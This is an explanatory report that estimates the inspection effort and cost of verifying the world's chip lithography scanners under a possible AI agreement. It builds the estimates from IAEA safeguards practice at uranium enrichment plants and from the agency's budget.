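# What it would cost to inspect the world's lithography scanners: estimates from the IAEA's work at uranium enrichment plants

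## What would scanner inspectors check, and why compare them with enrichment inspectors?

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, a thin disc that is later cut into chips. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image of a master plate, called a mask, and project it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The scanner exposes one small field, shifts the wafer and exposes the next until it has covered the whole surface. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or add new material, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so every wafer in a chip factory (a "fab") passes through scanners many times.

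EUV scanners print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Immersion DUV scanners shine deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water, which sharpens the image. They print coarser features than EUV scanners in a single exposure, but a fab can still make advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times. Legacy scanners, including the older machines called steppers, work without the water and print coarser layers and older kinds of chip. A leading fab owns all three classes, because even the newest chip has coarse layers.

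The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into AI hardware, and probably only two or three plants run the process behind most of them. Scanners also put a ceiling on output. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could count the lithography machines in a fab, or measure its floor area, to bound the number of chips it can produce. The bound is simple arithmetic:

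wafers per day = scanners × exposures per scanner per day ÷ exposures per wafer

As an illustration with assumed round numbers, an EUV scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day makes 3,000 exposures a day. If a chip design needs 20 EUV exposures, the scanner supports 150 finished wafers a day. At 60 large AI chips per wafer, that makes 9,000 chips a day, including defective ones. An immersion scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour for the same 20 hours, and needs three exposures to replace each EUV exposure, supports about 83 wafers a day. A scanner can't make chips without etching, deposition and cleaning tools, but a single machine missing from the records could still matter a good deal. Counting only EUV machines would miss the slower immersion route.

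### The IAEA and its enrichment plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations body that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Its accounting checks, inspections and monitoring are called safeguards. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the core routine. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors verify the accounts by measuring material on site, monitoring it with cameras and seals, and comparing each building with its declared layout. The system covers more than 700 declared facilities. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, stresses that the IAEA compares the state's own reports with inspection results and with outside information such as news, satellite images and tips from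 other states. To go undetected, a false declaration would have to agree with all three.

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of it, ordinary power reactors need roughly 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want around 90 percent. The plants discussed here spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter molecules from the heavier ones. An operator can reach weapons grade with the same machines by feeding the product through again or connecting the centrifuges differently. Inspectors therefore check that the plant makes only the amounts and enrichment levels the state has declared.

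### The checks in a fab

Suppose an international compute agency were set up to verify an agreement on AI chips. It would start with a register in which each fab lists every scanner by model, serial number and position on the factory floor, and would compare this with the makers' shipping and service records. The table lists the checks that would follow. The times are rough judgements and leave out travel and the routine of entering a cleanroom.

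| What the inspector wants to know | What the inspector does | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Is each declared scanner present? | Finds the machine and reads its serial number | Minutes per machine |
| Is it the machine the fab claims? | Compares the model and main modules with the maker's build record | Under an hour, or half a day with a test exposure |
| Has anyone moved or altered it? | Examines seals, position sensors and camera records, then the upgrade history | Minutes if the seals are intact, a day or more if not |
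| Does the fab use it as declared? | Compares exposure logs with wafer purchases and declared output, and samples unfinished chips | Days, plus laboratory work |
| Are there scanners the fab has not declared? | Walks the site against its floor plan and looks for hidden rooms | A day or more at a large fab |

Checking how scanners are used therefore takes much more inspection work than a roll call. For scale, Baker cites an IAEA publication on the yearly stocktaking at a large nuclear facility, which can occupy up to 10 inspectors for 7 to 14 days. That is as much as 70 to 140 person-days of inspection, where a person-day is one inspector on site for one day of at most eight hours. The facility usually has to shut down for the count.

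Baker's appendix on AI chips has the most detailed list of fab checks, organized by how a state might cheat. To catch a fab that declares its machines honestly but understates what they produce, Baker proposes putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking purchases of materials, and portal monitoring, which means a permanent checkpoint that examines what leaves the site. If a fab might be hiding extra machines, inspectors would search for them, check the building against its design, and examine incoming shipments for machines or their components. Visits to declared sites would not find an entirely secret fab, so for that case Baker proposes using satellites, intelligence, equipment suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections, which an agency calls at short notice to settle a suspicion about a particular place.

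Portal monitoring, in which inspectors check what passes through a site's gates, has a precedent for bulky equipment. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as Scher and colleagues recount, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it. An assembled EUV scanner is about the size of a bus, but it travels in pieces, so inspectors at the gate would need to recognise modules as well as whole machines.

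Checking for alterations is harder. Baker considers whether inspectors could open up chip-making machines to confirm that they build the required security features into each chip, but he warns that this might be much more difficult and disruptive than examining the chips afterwards, with greater risk to trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues would instead have inspectors sample chips, perhaps midway through production. Sampling works if the agreement governs what the chips contain, but inspectors would need the scanner's logs to find out how many wafers it exposed last month.

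### What researchers have proposed so far

Several groups have included fab inspections in their plans, mostly in a paragraph or a table row. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are the most confident. They rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible and ready within a year. They rate tracking raw materials and parts through the supply chain, including EUV machines, as medium and one to three years away. Both ratings assume strong political will for an agreement, which they compare to the American response to 9/11 but worldwide, and cheats with the resources of a major state. "Feasible" here means that inspectors could do the work if governments let them in.

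Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would put AI chip production under monitoring from fabrication onwards and stop production wherever tracking proved unworkable. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of the machines that make them would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. The draft is stricter about the machines because AI chips typically last a few years, whereas a country that joined, built up its fabs and then withdrew would keep producing chips for many more. The draft leaves the methods of monitoring to an unwritten annex.

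*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, concentrates on rules for computation. It concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify the regulation of AI work in data centres within a few years. Krawec discusses the closest equivalent to the register of scanners. She looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools, including the physical inventory listing, which is the itemised account of nuclear material that a facility must submit. Her AI version lists the hardware in a data centre, and she rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list. A register of scanners would need such a body too, but it would be far shorter, and the makers already know most of what belongs on it.

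None of this amounts to a budget. Scher and Thiergart grade fab inspection by feasibility and lead time, and Wasil and colleagues and Krawec describe their tools without estimating what they would cost. Baker comes closest, with what he calls back-of-the-envelope calculations. He compares the IAEA's roughly 2,900 field inspections a year with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres and a small number of leading fabs, and concludes that a similar number of inspections would be more than enough. He also estimates that if the average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, the lost output equals 0.002 percent of gross world product. For inspecting AI chips he puts the loss at 0.006 percent, using assumptions chosen to be unfavourable to his own case.

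Those figures do not carry over to scanners, for two reasons. First, Baker assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting it, and adds, "Otherwise, costs could be much higher." Second, inspectors would have to check a much larger share of scanners than of chips. Baker supposes that a serious violation takes at least 10,000 chips. If those are hidden among 600,000, his formula gives about 137 random checks for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If five scanners are missing out of 1,000, inspectors must check about 370 to have the same chance of noticing, and if even one missing scanner is too many, they must check 900.

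The proposals would also cover only some of the world's scanners. Baker writes about cutting-edge fabs, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge chips. To account for the whole installed base, meaning every scanner now in a factory, an agency would have to cover thousands of machines in hundreds of fabs.

### How far the enrichment comparison holds

Baker argues that verifying AI treaties would plausibly resemble nuclear verification in several ways. The rules would bind companies as well as governments, inspectors would have to work around sensitive information, cheaters could be well funded, and the task would be to check national inventories of goods with both civilian and military uses. Enrichment plants and fabs are also alike in that a handful of suppliers builds their key machines. Centrifuge designs are closely held secrets, as are a fab's recipes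 and the state of its production, so both kinds of operator have reason to limit what a visitor sees. In both, the forbidden activity uses the same equipment as the permitted one. A centrifuge can enrich past reactor grade, and a scanner can print phone processors and AI chips on the same day. Enrichment is therefore about the best evidence available on what it costs to carefully inspect a secretive and expensive commercial plant.

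The comparison is misleading about what inspectors measure. Inspectors can account for enriched uranium by its weight and enrichment level. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and the closing stock, and check whether the remainder is larger than measurement error can explain. They can do most of this by measuring the cylinders of gas that enter and leave, without examining thousands of centrifuges one by one. Chips have no equivalent measurement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell a chip's function and capabilities from the outside, though they think AI chips are identifiable for now by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. A fab could account for every wafer and still be printing prohibited patterns on them. The IAEA's person-days are therefore a much better guide to the effort of visiting one sensitive site than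 to the effort per machine.

There are also more fabs than enrichment plants. Enrichment plants are a small part of the 700-odd facilities under safeguards, so an inspectorate can know each one well. With hundreds of fabs, travel, access agreements and local knowledge would make up a larger share of the cost. But a scanner is easier to track than gas in a cylinder, because removing one takes longer than an afternoon.

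Counts of inspection days also leave out the IAEA's dependence on national intelligence agencies. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from these agencies were mainly or entirely responsible for the investigations; in Iraq, the IAEA had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. A compute agency modelled on enrichment inspections would depend on such tips too, although scanner makers, who service their machines for years after the sale, could tell it things that the IAEA has rarely been able to learn about centrifuges. Baker also doubted in 2023 that states would accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, because AI security ranked low among their priorities, but thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

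### Where governments stand

All of these plans come from researchers, and no compute agency exists. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and they propose reaching the agreement in stages. In July 2026, Krawec still found no international regulatory body for AI. Governments do have export controls, and over the past few years the United States has restricted sales of AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment to dozens of countries. Those rules limit who may buy a scanner, but they do not give international inspectors a right to enter the fabs where scanners are already installed.

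## How many inspection days does an enrichment plant take?

The IAEA spends roughly 80 to 130 person-days a year inspecting a commercial centrifuge plant. The yearly stocktaking takes between a third and a half of that time, monthly visits take most of the rest, and a few unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls may add to the total.

The most useful breakdown is in Fishbone and Sanborn (1994), *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*. To estimate the work needed to verify a ban on making new plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, the two Brookhaven National Laboratory analysts set out the effort that the IAEA typically spent on each kind of nuclear facility. They warn that a person-day is a loose unit, because an inspector uses up one person-day whether they spend an hour in a plant or a whole shift.

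### The stocktaking and the monthly visits

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a cheat could use the material in a weapon. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), a guide that two American national laboratories wrote for plant builders, explains the targets. Inspectors aim to detect within one month the production of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or above), which is roughly enough for a bomb. They allow a year to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, because a cheat would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

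Once a year the operator measures and lists all the uranium on site, and the inspectors check the list. At a large plant this may take 10 inspectors five working days, or 50 person-days. Most of the work is on the steel cylinders that store uranium hexafluoride, the compound the centrifuges spin as a gas. The inspectors count the cylinders, weigh a random selection and measure the enrichment through the steel with a gamma-ray detector. Because the reading depends on the thickness of the steel, they measure that too, with an ultrasonic gauge. They also send samples for laboratory analysis and replace hundreds of seals, mainly on cylinders of tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. If the unexplained gap between the records and the measurements approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA may ask to measure more, including the uranium stuck in the pipes of the centrifuge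 halls.

The monthly visits cover what has moved since the last one. Inspectors check a sample of the cylinders that have arrived, the cylinders going in and out of the process, and those waiting to leave. The operator has to hold uranium back until they have seen it. Fishbone and Sanborn allow a smaller team for the stocktaking than Durst and colleagues do, and their total for a typical operating plant is:

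25 (stocktaking) + 5 × 2 (interim stock checks) + 11 × 4 (monthly checks on movements) = 79 person-days a year

Using the 10-inspector stocktaking instead raises the total to 104. Fishbone and Sanborn give the same figure for plants that enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needs much larger buildings and far more electricity than centrifuges do. The total excludes design checks. Inspectors re-examine the plant's declared layout at least once a year, and they may visit every month during construction.

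For comparison, Fishbone and Sanborn allow 9 person-days for an ordinary power reactor and 80 for a factory making low-enriched fuel. Reactors take less because their fuel comes in separate pieces that an inspector can count, whereas an enrichment plant handles uranium in bulk. Scanners can also be counted, so checking that each one in a fab is present should take an effort closer to that for a reactor.

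Fishbone and Sanborn give estimates for two lighter versions of the routine. The first cuts the stocktaking to 10 person-days and halves the monthly checks, for a total of 42 person-days, though they do not say whether it would detect cheating. The second, for a plant that has shut down but could still produce, takes 16. Durst and colleagues describe replacing the monthly visits with three to six short-notice random inspections a year. If each takes four person-days, like a monthly check, the yearly total is between 37 and 74 person-days, depending mostly on the size of the stocktaking.

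### Unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls

Inspectors measure the cylinders of uranium to check what the plant declares. An operator could still feed undeclared uranium into the centrifuges, or reconnect them to reach weapons grade. Inspectors therefore have reason to enter the halls where the centrifuges stand in linked groups called cascades, but those halls also contain the technology that operators most want to hide. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project tried to settle this conflict in the early 1980s. Its participants were Australia, Japan, the United States, the three countries behind the European enrichment company Urenco (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany), the IAEA, and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate.

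Inspectors enter the centrifuge hall under an agreed arrangement called "limited frequency unannounced access". They arrive at random times, and the operator must let them in within two hours (Boyer, 2014, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*). Plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the standard measure of how much enriching a plant does) receive 4 to 12 of these visits a year. Negotiated procedures limit what the inspectors see. The two-hour limit matters because an operator would struggle to undo a change of piping in that time.

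The visits add only 8 to 24 person-days a year if two inspectors make each one, and none when the inspectors were coming to the plant that day anyway. Added to the 104 above, they bring the total for a large plant to as much as 128. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA model agreement behind most safeguards, permits inspectors to make some of their routine visits without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

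The visits have a weakness at the biggest plants. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, studied a plant that could do 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors, and was divided into eight units. If the operator re-piped one unit and kept feeding it from the other seven, the plant could make material for about 17 bombs in a month. Because an operator could explain a stopped unit as maintenance, inspectors would have to ask for access to the hall each time one stopped, which would burden both sides. The researchers would rather install instruments that detect re-piping between visits than send more people.

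### Urenco and Rokkasho

The large-plant total of 104 to 128 person-days is the natural starting point for Urenco's plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, which each have a capacity of several thousand tonnes. Both countries also belong to Euratom, whose inspectors visit the same sites. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, 1996), the update of the Brookhaven study, reports that new working arrangements with Euratom might save the IAEA half its inspection effort in member states. On that basis, the IAEA's own share at Almelo or Gronau would be roughly 50 to 65 person-days. The operator's burden would fall by less, because Euratom's inspectors would still visit.

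Japan's enrichment plant at Rokkasho is much smaller. The typical 79 person-days, plus 4 to 12 unannounced visits by two inspectors, would total 87 to 103 person-days. If random inspections have replaced the monthly visits there, 40 to 60 is more plausible. All these ranges are estimates based on typical plants, not counts from the plants themselves.

A compute agency should expect the same overlap. A government or regional body that already inspects the fabs in its territory could take over part of the work, but the agency would have to decide how far to trust it.

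### The legal ceiling

Paragraph 80 of the model agreement limits how much routine inspection the IAEA can do at each facility that holds or processes more than a small quantity of nuclear material. The limit is in man-days (person-days), and 300 man-days make a man-year.

| Kind of facility | Most routine inspection allowed per year |
|---|---|
| Reactors and sealed stores | One sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days |
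| Other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E man-days, or 450 if that is more |
| All other plants | One third of a man-year (100 man-days) plus 0.4 × E man-days |

Here E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. For plutonium it is simply the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction:

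effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × enrichment²

A tonne of uranium enriched to 5 percent therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5 effective kilograms, and a tonne enriched to 90 percent counts as 810. Under the agreement, natural uranium counts as 0.0001 of its weight, and depleted uranium, at 0.5 percent or below, counts as 0.00005.

Only the middle row of the table takes a square root. The last row uses plain E, both in the IAEA text and in East Germany's safeguards agreement, printed in full in the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972). Mistakenly taking the square root in that row would cut the ceiling on inspection days for a big enrichment plant by about four fifths.

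One example is the plant that Goldston and colleagues describe, which has a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year and produces about 45 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent a month, or 540 tonnes a year.

E = 540,000 kg × 0.05² = 1,350 effective kilograms

ceiling = 100 + 0.4 × 1,350 = 640 man-days a year

The ceiling of 640 man-days applies if the product stays at or below 5 percent. The more detailed design enriches its product to 5.05 percent, which moves the plant into the middle row of the table. E rises only slightly, to 1,377, but the ceiling becomes 30 × √1,377, or about 1,110 man-days. Tails also count toward E. The plant makes roughly ten tonnes of tails for each tonne of product, and shipping them all out would raise the 640 man-days to about 750. An old plant with 50,000 tonnes of tails would have 2,500 effective kilograms in tails alone, so its ceiling would be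 at least 1,100 man-days whatever it produced that year.

Actual effort is far below the ceiling. The 104 person-days for a large plant is 16 percent of 640 and 9 percent of 1,110. For a power reactor, Fishbone and Sanborn's 9 person-days is 18 percent of the allowed 50. The model agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum that will do the job, and a tight budget limits it further. The ceiling is evidence of how much intrusion governments were prepared to accept in a treaty, but it is a poor forecast of what inspectors do. An estimate for fabs that started from 640 person-days would be about six times too high.

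The ceiling also applies only to routine inspections. If the IAEA finds a state's explanations inadequate, it can seek special inspections, which do not count towards the limit. Inspectors can go well beyond routine inspection if a state agrees, as Iran did.

### Iran as the upper bound

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and let inspectors into its enrichment buildings at Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked. Inspectors also monitored things that safeguards seldom cover, such as stored centrifuge parts. The IAEA set up a dedicated office for this work in its Department of Safeguards, with more than 250 staff. It moved most of them from elsewhere in the department without permanently replacing them. The IAEA later put the whole department at around 870 people, including about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent into the field.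 The Iran office was equal to more than a quarter of the department, although some of its staff never entered a plant.

Yukiya Amano, who led the IAEA while the deal was in force, said the agency spent about 3,000 calendar days a year in the field in Iran. That count is broader than person-days of inspection because it also includes design checks, visits under the stronger "additional protocol", travel and rest. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) records 13,611.5 such days worldwide, so Iran's 3,000 were equal to about 22 percent of the total.

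Converting these 3,000 days into person-days for a single plant requires two assumptions. The first is that an inspector entered a facility on half of those days, and the second is that 60 percent of those entries were at Iran's three centrifuge plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. That gives 900 person-days, or 300 per plant, though either share could be off by a third or more. As a check, two inspectors visiting one plant every day of the year would use 730 person-days. A total of 300 is consistent with inspectors entering a plant on most working days, usually alone, or every few days in pairs.

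Inspecting Iran took about three times the effort of inspecting a large commercial plant because other governments did not trust it. Plant size does not explain the difference, since Boyer modelled Natanz, shortly before the deal, at about 9 tonnes of separative work a year, less than a four-hundredth of the capacity of the 4,000-tonne plant. Similarly, a few fabs in distrusted countries would probably take up a much larger share of a compute agency's inspectors than their share of the world's scanners.

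The effort also depended on Iran's consent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring measures. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Starting in August, some returned to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power reactor. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume wider inspections, but Iran abandoned that agreement in November. By the end of 2025 inspectors had still not entered the bombed enrichment plants in Iran, which a few years earlier had been the most heavily inspected country in the world. They could no longer verify its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which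 the IAEA had estimated at about 440 kilograms.

### Figures for the later arithmetic

The table gives rounded values for one plant. They are judgements built from the sums above, and the IAEA has endorsed none of them.

| Case | Person-days of inspection per plant per year | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | A lighter regime, or a small stocktaking plus a few random inspections |
| Central | 100 | A large commercial plant with a 10-inspector stocktaking and monthly visits |
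| High | 300 | A plant in a distrusted state, at roughly the intensity of the Iran deal |

The central figure is the best supported, because two independent descriptions of the routine give results within about 25 percent of it. The low figure assumes that the lighter checks would still detect cheating, and the high figure depends on the two guesses about how inspectors in Iran divided their time. All three leave out travel, design checks and analysis at headquarters, so they understate the staff an inspectorate needs. By Fishbone and Sanborn's count, about 200 IAEA inspectors did roughly 8,100 person-days of inspection a year in the early 1990s, or about 40 each. At that rate, the central figure is equivalent to two and a half full-time inspectors per plant.

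## What does the IAEA pay for an inspection, and how tight is its budget?

Each day an IAEA inspector spends in the field costs the agency about €12,000. About 40 percent of that pays for the divisions that carry out the inspections, and the rest pays for equipment, laboratories, computers, analysts and managers. Governments have restrained the agency's verification budget since the 1980s, and the IAEA now seeks almost a quarter of the money it wants for this work from voluntary contributions.

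### The cost of a field day

The IAEA's regular budget comes almost entirely from its member states' compulsory dues. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of it to nuclear verification in 2026, the same as in 2025 and 39 percent of the agency's operating budget. It lists another €40.2 million of verification work and €11.1 million of long-term investment as "unfunded", meaning the agency needs donors to pay for them. With €1 million of investment from the regular budget, the whole verification programme would cost €223.7 million.

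IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. For 2025, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement, Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, gives nearly 3,000 activities at more than 1,400 sites. Dividing the budget by the field days gives the full cost of one day:

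€171.4 million ÷ 14,000 = about €12,200 per calendar day in the field

This calculation divides a 2026 budget by a 2023 count of days. If the loss of access to Iranian plants has since cut the total to 13,000 days, the cost per day rises to about €13,200.

The table divides each part of the 2026 verification budget by the same 14,000 days.

| What the money pays for | € million | € per field day |
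|---|---|---|
| The three divisions that inspect and evaluate states | 68.6 | 4,900 |
| Instruments, including cameras, seals and detectors | 25.0 | 1,780 |
| Computer systems and information security | 18.2 | 1,300 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 1,290 |
| Analysis of state reports, satellite images and open sources | 14.4 | 1,030 |
| Laboratories and samples | 12.6 | 900 |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 | 680 |
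| Special projects and other verification tasks | 5.1 | 360 |
| Total | 171.4 | 12,240 |

Even the first row covers more than time in the field, because the inspection divisions also write a yearly evaluation of each state. Travel is a small part of the cost. The whole agency, including its work on medicine, farming and reactor safety, budgets €18.2 million for travel, which would come to only €1,300 per field day even if safeguards inspectors used all of it.

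The IAEA spends €324.1 million, or 74 percent of its operating budget, on salaries and benefits. That is about €143,000 for each of its 2,274 full-time posts, assuming that the regular budget pays for all of them. An inspector probably costs more, since the average includes support staff on lower grades.

The number of field days per inspector depends on who is counted as an inspector. The roughly 275 people whom the IAEA regularly sends into the field average 51 calendar days there a year. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a 2026 opinion article by John Tilemann and John Carlson in The Korea Times, mentions "some 800" inspectors, which would mean fewer than 18 days each. But the whole safeguards department has only about 870 people, so the 800 probably includes analysts, technicians and managers. The lower headcount is the better basis for planning. By that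 count, the department employs about two other people for every inspector it regularly sends out.

### From field days to the cost of a plant

The effort at an enrichment plant is in person-days of inspection, so its cost needs a conversion. If an inspector enters a facility on half of all field days, as assumed for Iran, 14,000 field days yield 7,000 person-days at about €24,500 each. If the share is 60 percent, the cost is about €20,400. The full yearly costs for the three cases of enrichment plant are then:

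| Case | Person-days a year | Full cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | €0.8–1.0 million |
| Central | 100 | €2.0–2.4 million |
| High | 300 | €6.1–7.3 million |

These are average costs. If the IAEA took on one more plant, it would not need another computer system or layer of managers, so the extra cost might be closer to the inspection divisions' €4,900 per field day. At that rate, the central case would cost between €0.8 million and €1 million. A new compute agency would have to build all its support systems and management from scratch, so the full average is the safer guide to its costs.

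Even the full average leaves out some costs that a separate agency would have. The IAEA budgets €94.6 million centrally for leadership, lawyers, auditors, finance and personnel staff, and buildings. Verification accounts for about half of the agency's other operating spending. Assigning it the same share of the central budget would add €47.5 million a year and raise the cost of a field day to about €15,600. Including the unfunded work and all the planned investment would raise it to roughly €19,400.

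Governments also contribute in kind. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a network of 26 outside laboratories that help analyse samples, and national authorities that supply cameras and write software for shared monitoring systems. A compute agency couldn't count on such partners in its first years. Scanner makers might provide some of this help, but they have a commercial interest in the customers whose machines the agency would check.

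### What the equipment costs

The IAEA budgets €25 million a year to buy, develop and maintain its instruments, and publishes this as a total without prices for single cameras or seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples. Spending the whole instrument budget on cameras would come to about €18,000 per camera a year, so that is an upper limit. The laboratory budget works out at about €12,600 a sample, though it also covers shipping, sampling kits and quality checks.

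Upkeep is a large part of the expense, because when a camera fails, inspectors may have to do a new count to fill the gap in the record. The IAEA says its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors are available more than 99.9 percent of the time, which it credits to preventive maintenance and backup parts. It also has to replace whole generations of equipment. By mid-2025 it had almost finished replacing its older cameras and was phasing in a seal that inspectors can check on the spot. Inspectors had to take the previous type, a cheap piece of metal, back to headquarters for verification, which added labour.

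There are two ways to estimate the yearly equipment cost of one enrichment plant. The first assumes that equipment cost is proportional to the days inspectors spend in the field. At €1,780 per field day, a plant with 100 person-days of inspection would use roughly €300,000 to €360,000 of equipment a year. This may be too high, since reactors and spent fuel stores rely heavily on cameras and seals but take few inspection days.

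The second estimate builds up from a list of equipment. Its prices are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

| Equipment | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| 10 cameras at €25,000 each, including installation | €250,000 |
| 4 monitors that measure enrichment through the pipe wall, at €150,000 each | €600,000 |
| Seals, seal readers and portable detectors | €100,000 |
| Total purchase | €950,000 |

Replacing all the equipment every eight years would cost about €119,000 a year, and upkeep at 10 percent of the purchase price would add €95,000, for a total of €214,000. The two methods together suggest €200,000 to €350,000 a year for a large plant. The prices could easily be off by half. Even so, the equipment would cost much less than the people who use it and interpret its data.

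### How the budget came to be flat

Tilemann (a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general) and Carlson trace the restraint to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors to international organisations. From the 1960s the group consulted on how to contain the costs of bodies whose membership was growing quickly. In the 1980s it began to press for "zero real growth" across the United Nations system, which means that budgets may rise no faster than inflation. The IAEA has worked under this policy since 1985. Some governments later moved to "zero nominal growth", which keeps a budget at the same sum, so its value falls as prices rise.

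Members made exceptions in 2003, when they agreed to phase in extra money for safeguards, and in 2023, when they approved a revised budget that made up for part of a surge in inflation. For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth with a price adjustment of 3.8 percent a year. Members instead chose the stricter rule of no increase at all, which removed €51 million from the proposed budget over the two years.

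Verification's share of that loss is nearly €20 million over 2026 and 2027, about as much as one of the smaller inspection divisions spends in a year. A 3.8 percent rise on €171.4 million would have added €6.5 million in 2026, and a second such rise would have put the 2027 budget €13.3 million above its actual level.

Meanwhile the workload has grown. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* reported a 24 percent increase in nuclear material under safeguards since 2010. The number of sites rose from 1,314 in 2018 to more than 1,400 in 2025. Laboratories received about 11 percent more samples in 2022–2023 than in the two years before, although the pandemic probably reduced the earlier number. Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, said when the agency published its 2024 results that the workload would "only keep growing" (IAEA). The agency is preparing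 to monitor a Japanese factory for plutonium-based fuel and underground stores for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden.

### Late payments

Late payments from members make a flat budget harder to manage. The IAEA ran short of cash in 2023, recovered in 2024 after a good response from members, and was short again by November 2025. AllMind's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, a market-news site's automated summary of a speech by Director General Rafael Grossi, put overdue dues at about €135 million and said the payroll was at risk. The figure is second-hand and needs checking against the agency's accounts. If it is right, members owed nearly a third of a year's dues, or about five months of the agency's spending on staff.

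Tilemann and Carlson report that in June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. They blame the United States and China, which together are charged 45 percent of the budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. The two countries' share of the €439 million that the IAEA charges its members for 2026 is about €198 million, more than the entire verification budget.

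The IAEA's only sanction against members that pay late is to take away their vote once they are more than two years in arrears, so a government can pay many months late without a penalty. Tilemann and Carlson argue that the threat has prevented long defaults but not disruption from uncertain income, such as postponed or cancelled work. A compute agency would be exposed in the same way if a few large chip-making countries supplied most of its income and were also the countries it inspected most.

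### What the shortage has changed

The clearest effect on staffing was the Iran office, which the IAEA set up largely by taking resources from its other safeguards work. Donors have also become more important. Unfunded work and investment make up 23 percent of the €223.7 million verification programme for 2026. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, a guide for potential supporters, invites foundations, universities and private companies, as well as governments, to help develop the agency's tools.

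A donor can pay for a detector, a training course or a piece of software and leave the IAEA to use it. Donations are less suitable for inspections because a donor might influence which countries the agency examines, and the inspections would stop if the donations did. Tilemann and Carlson warn that relying on such money can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities.

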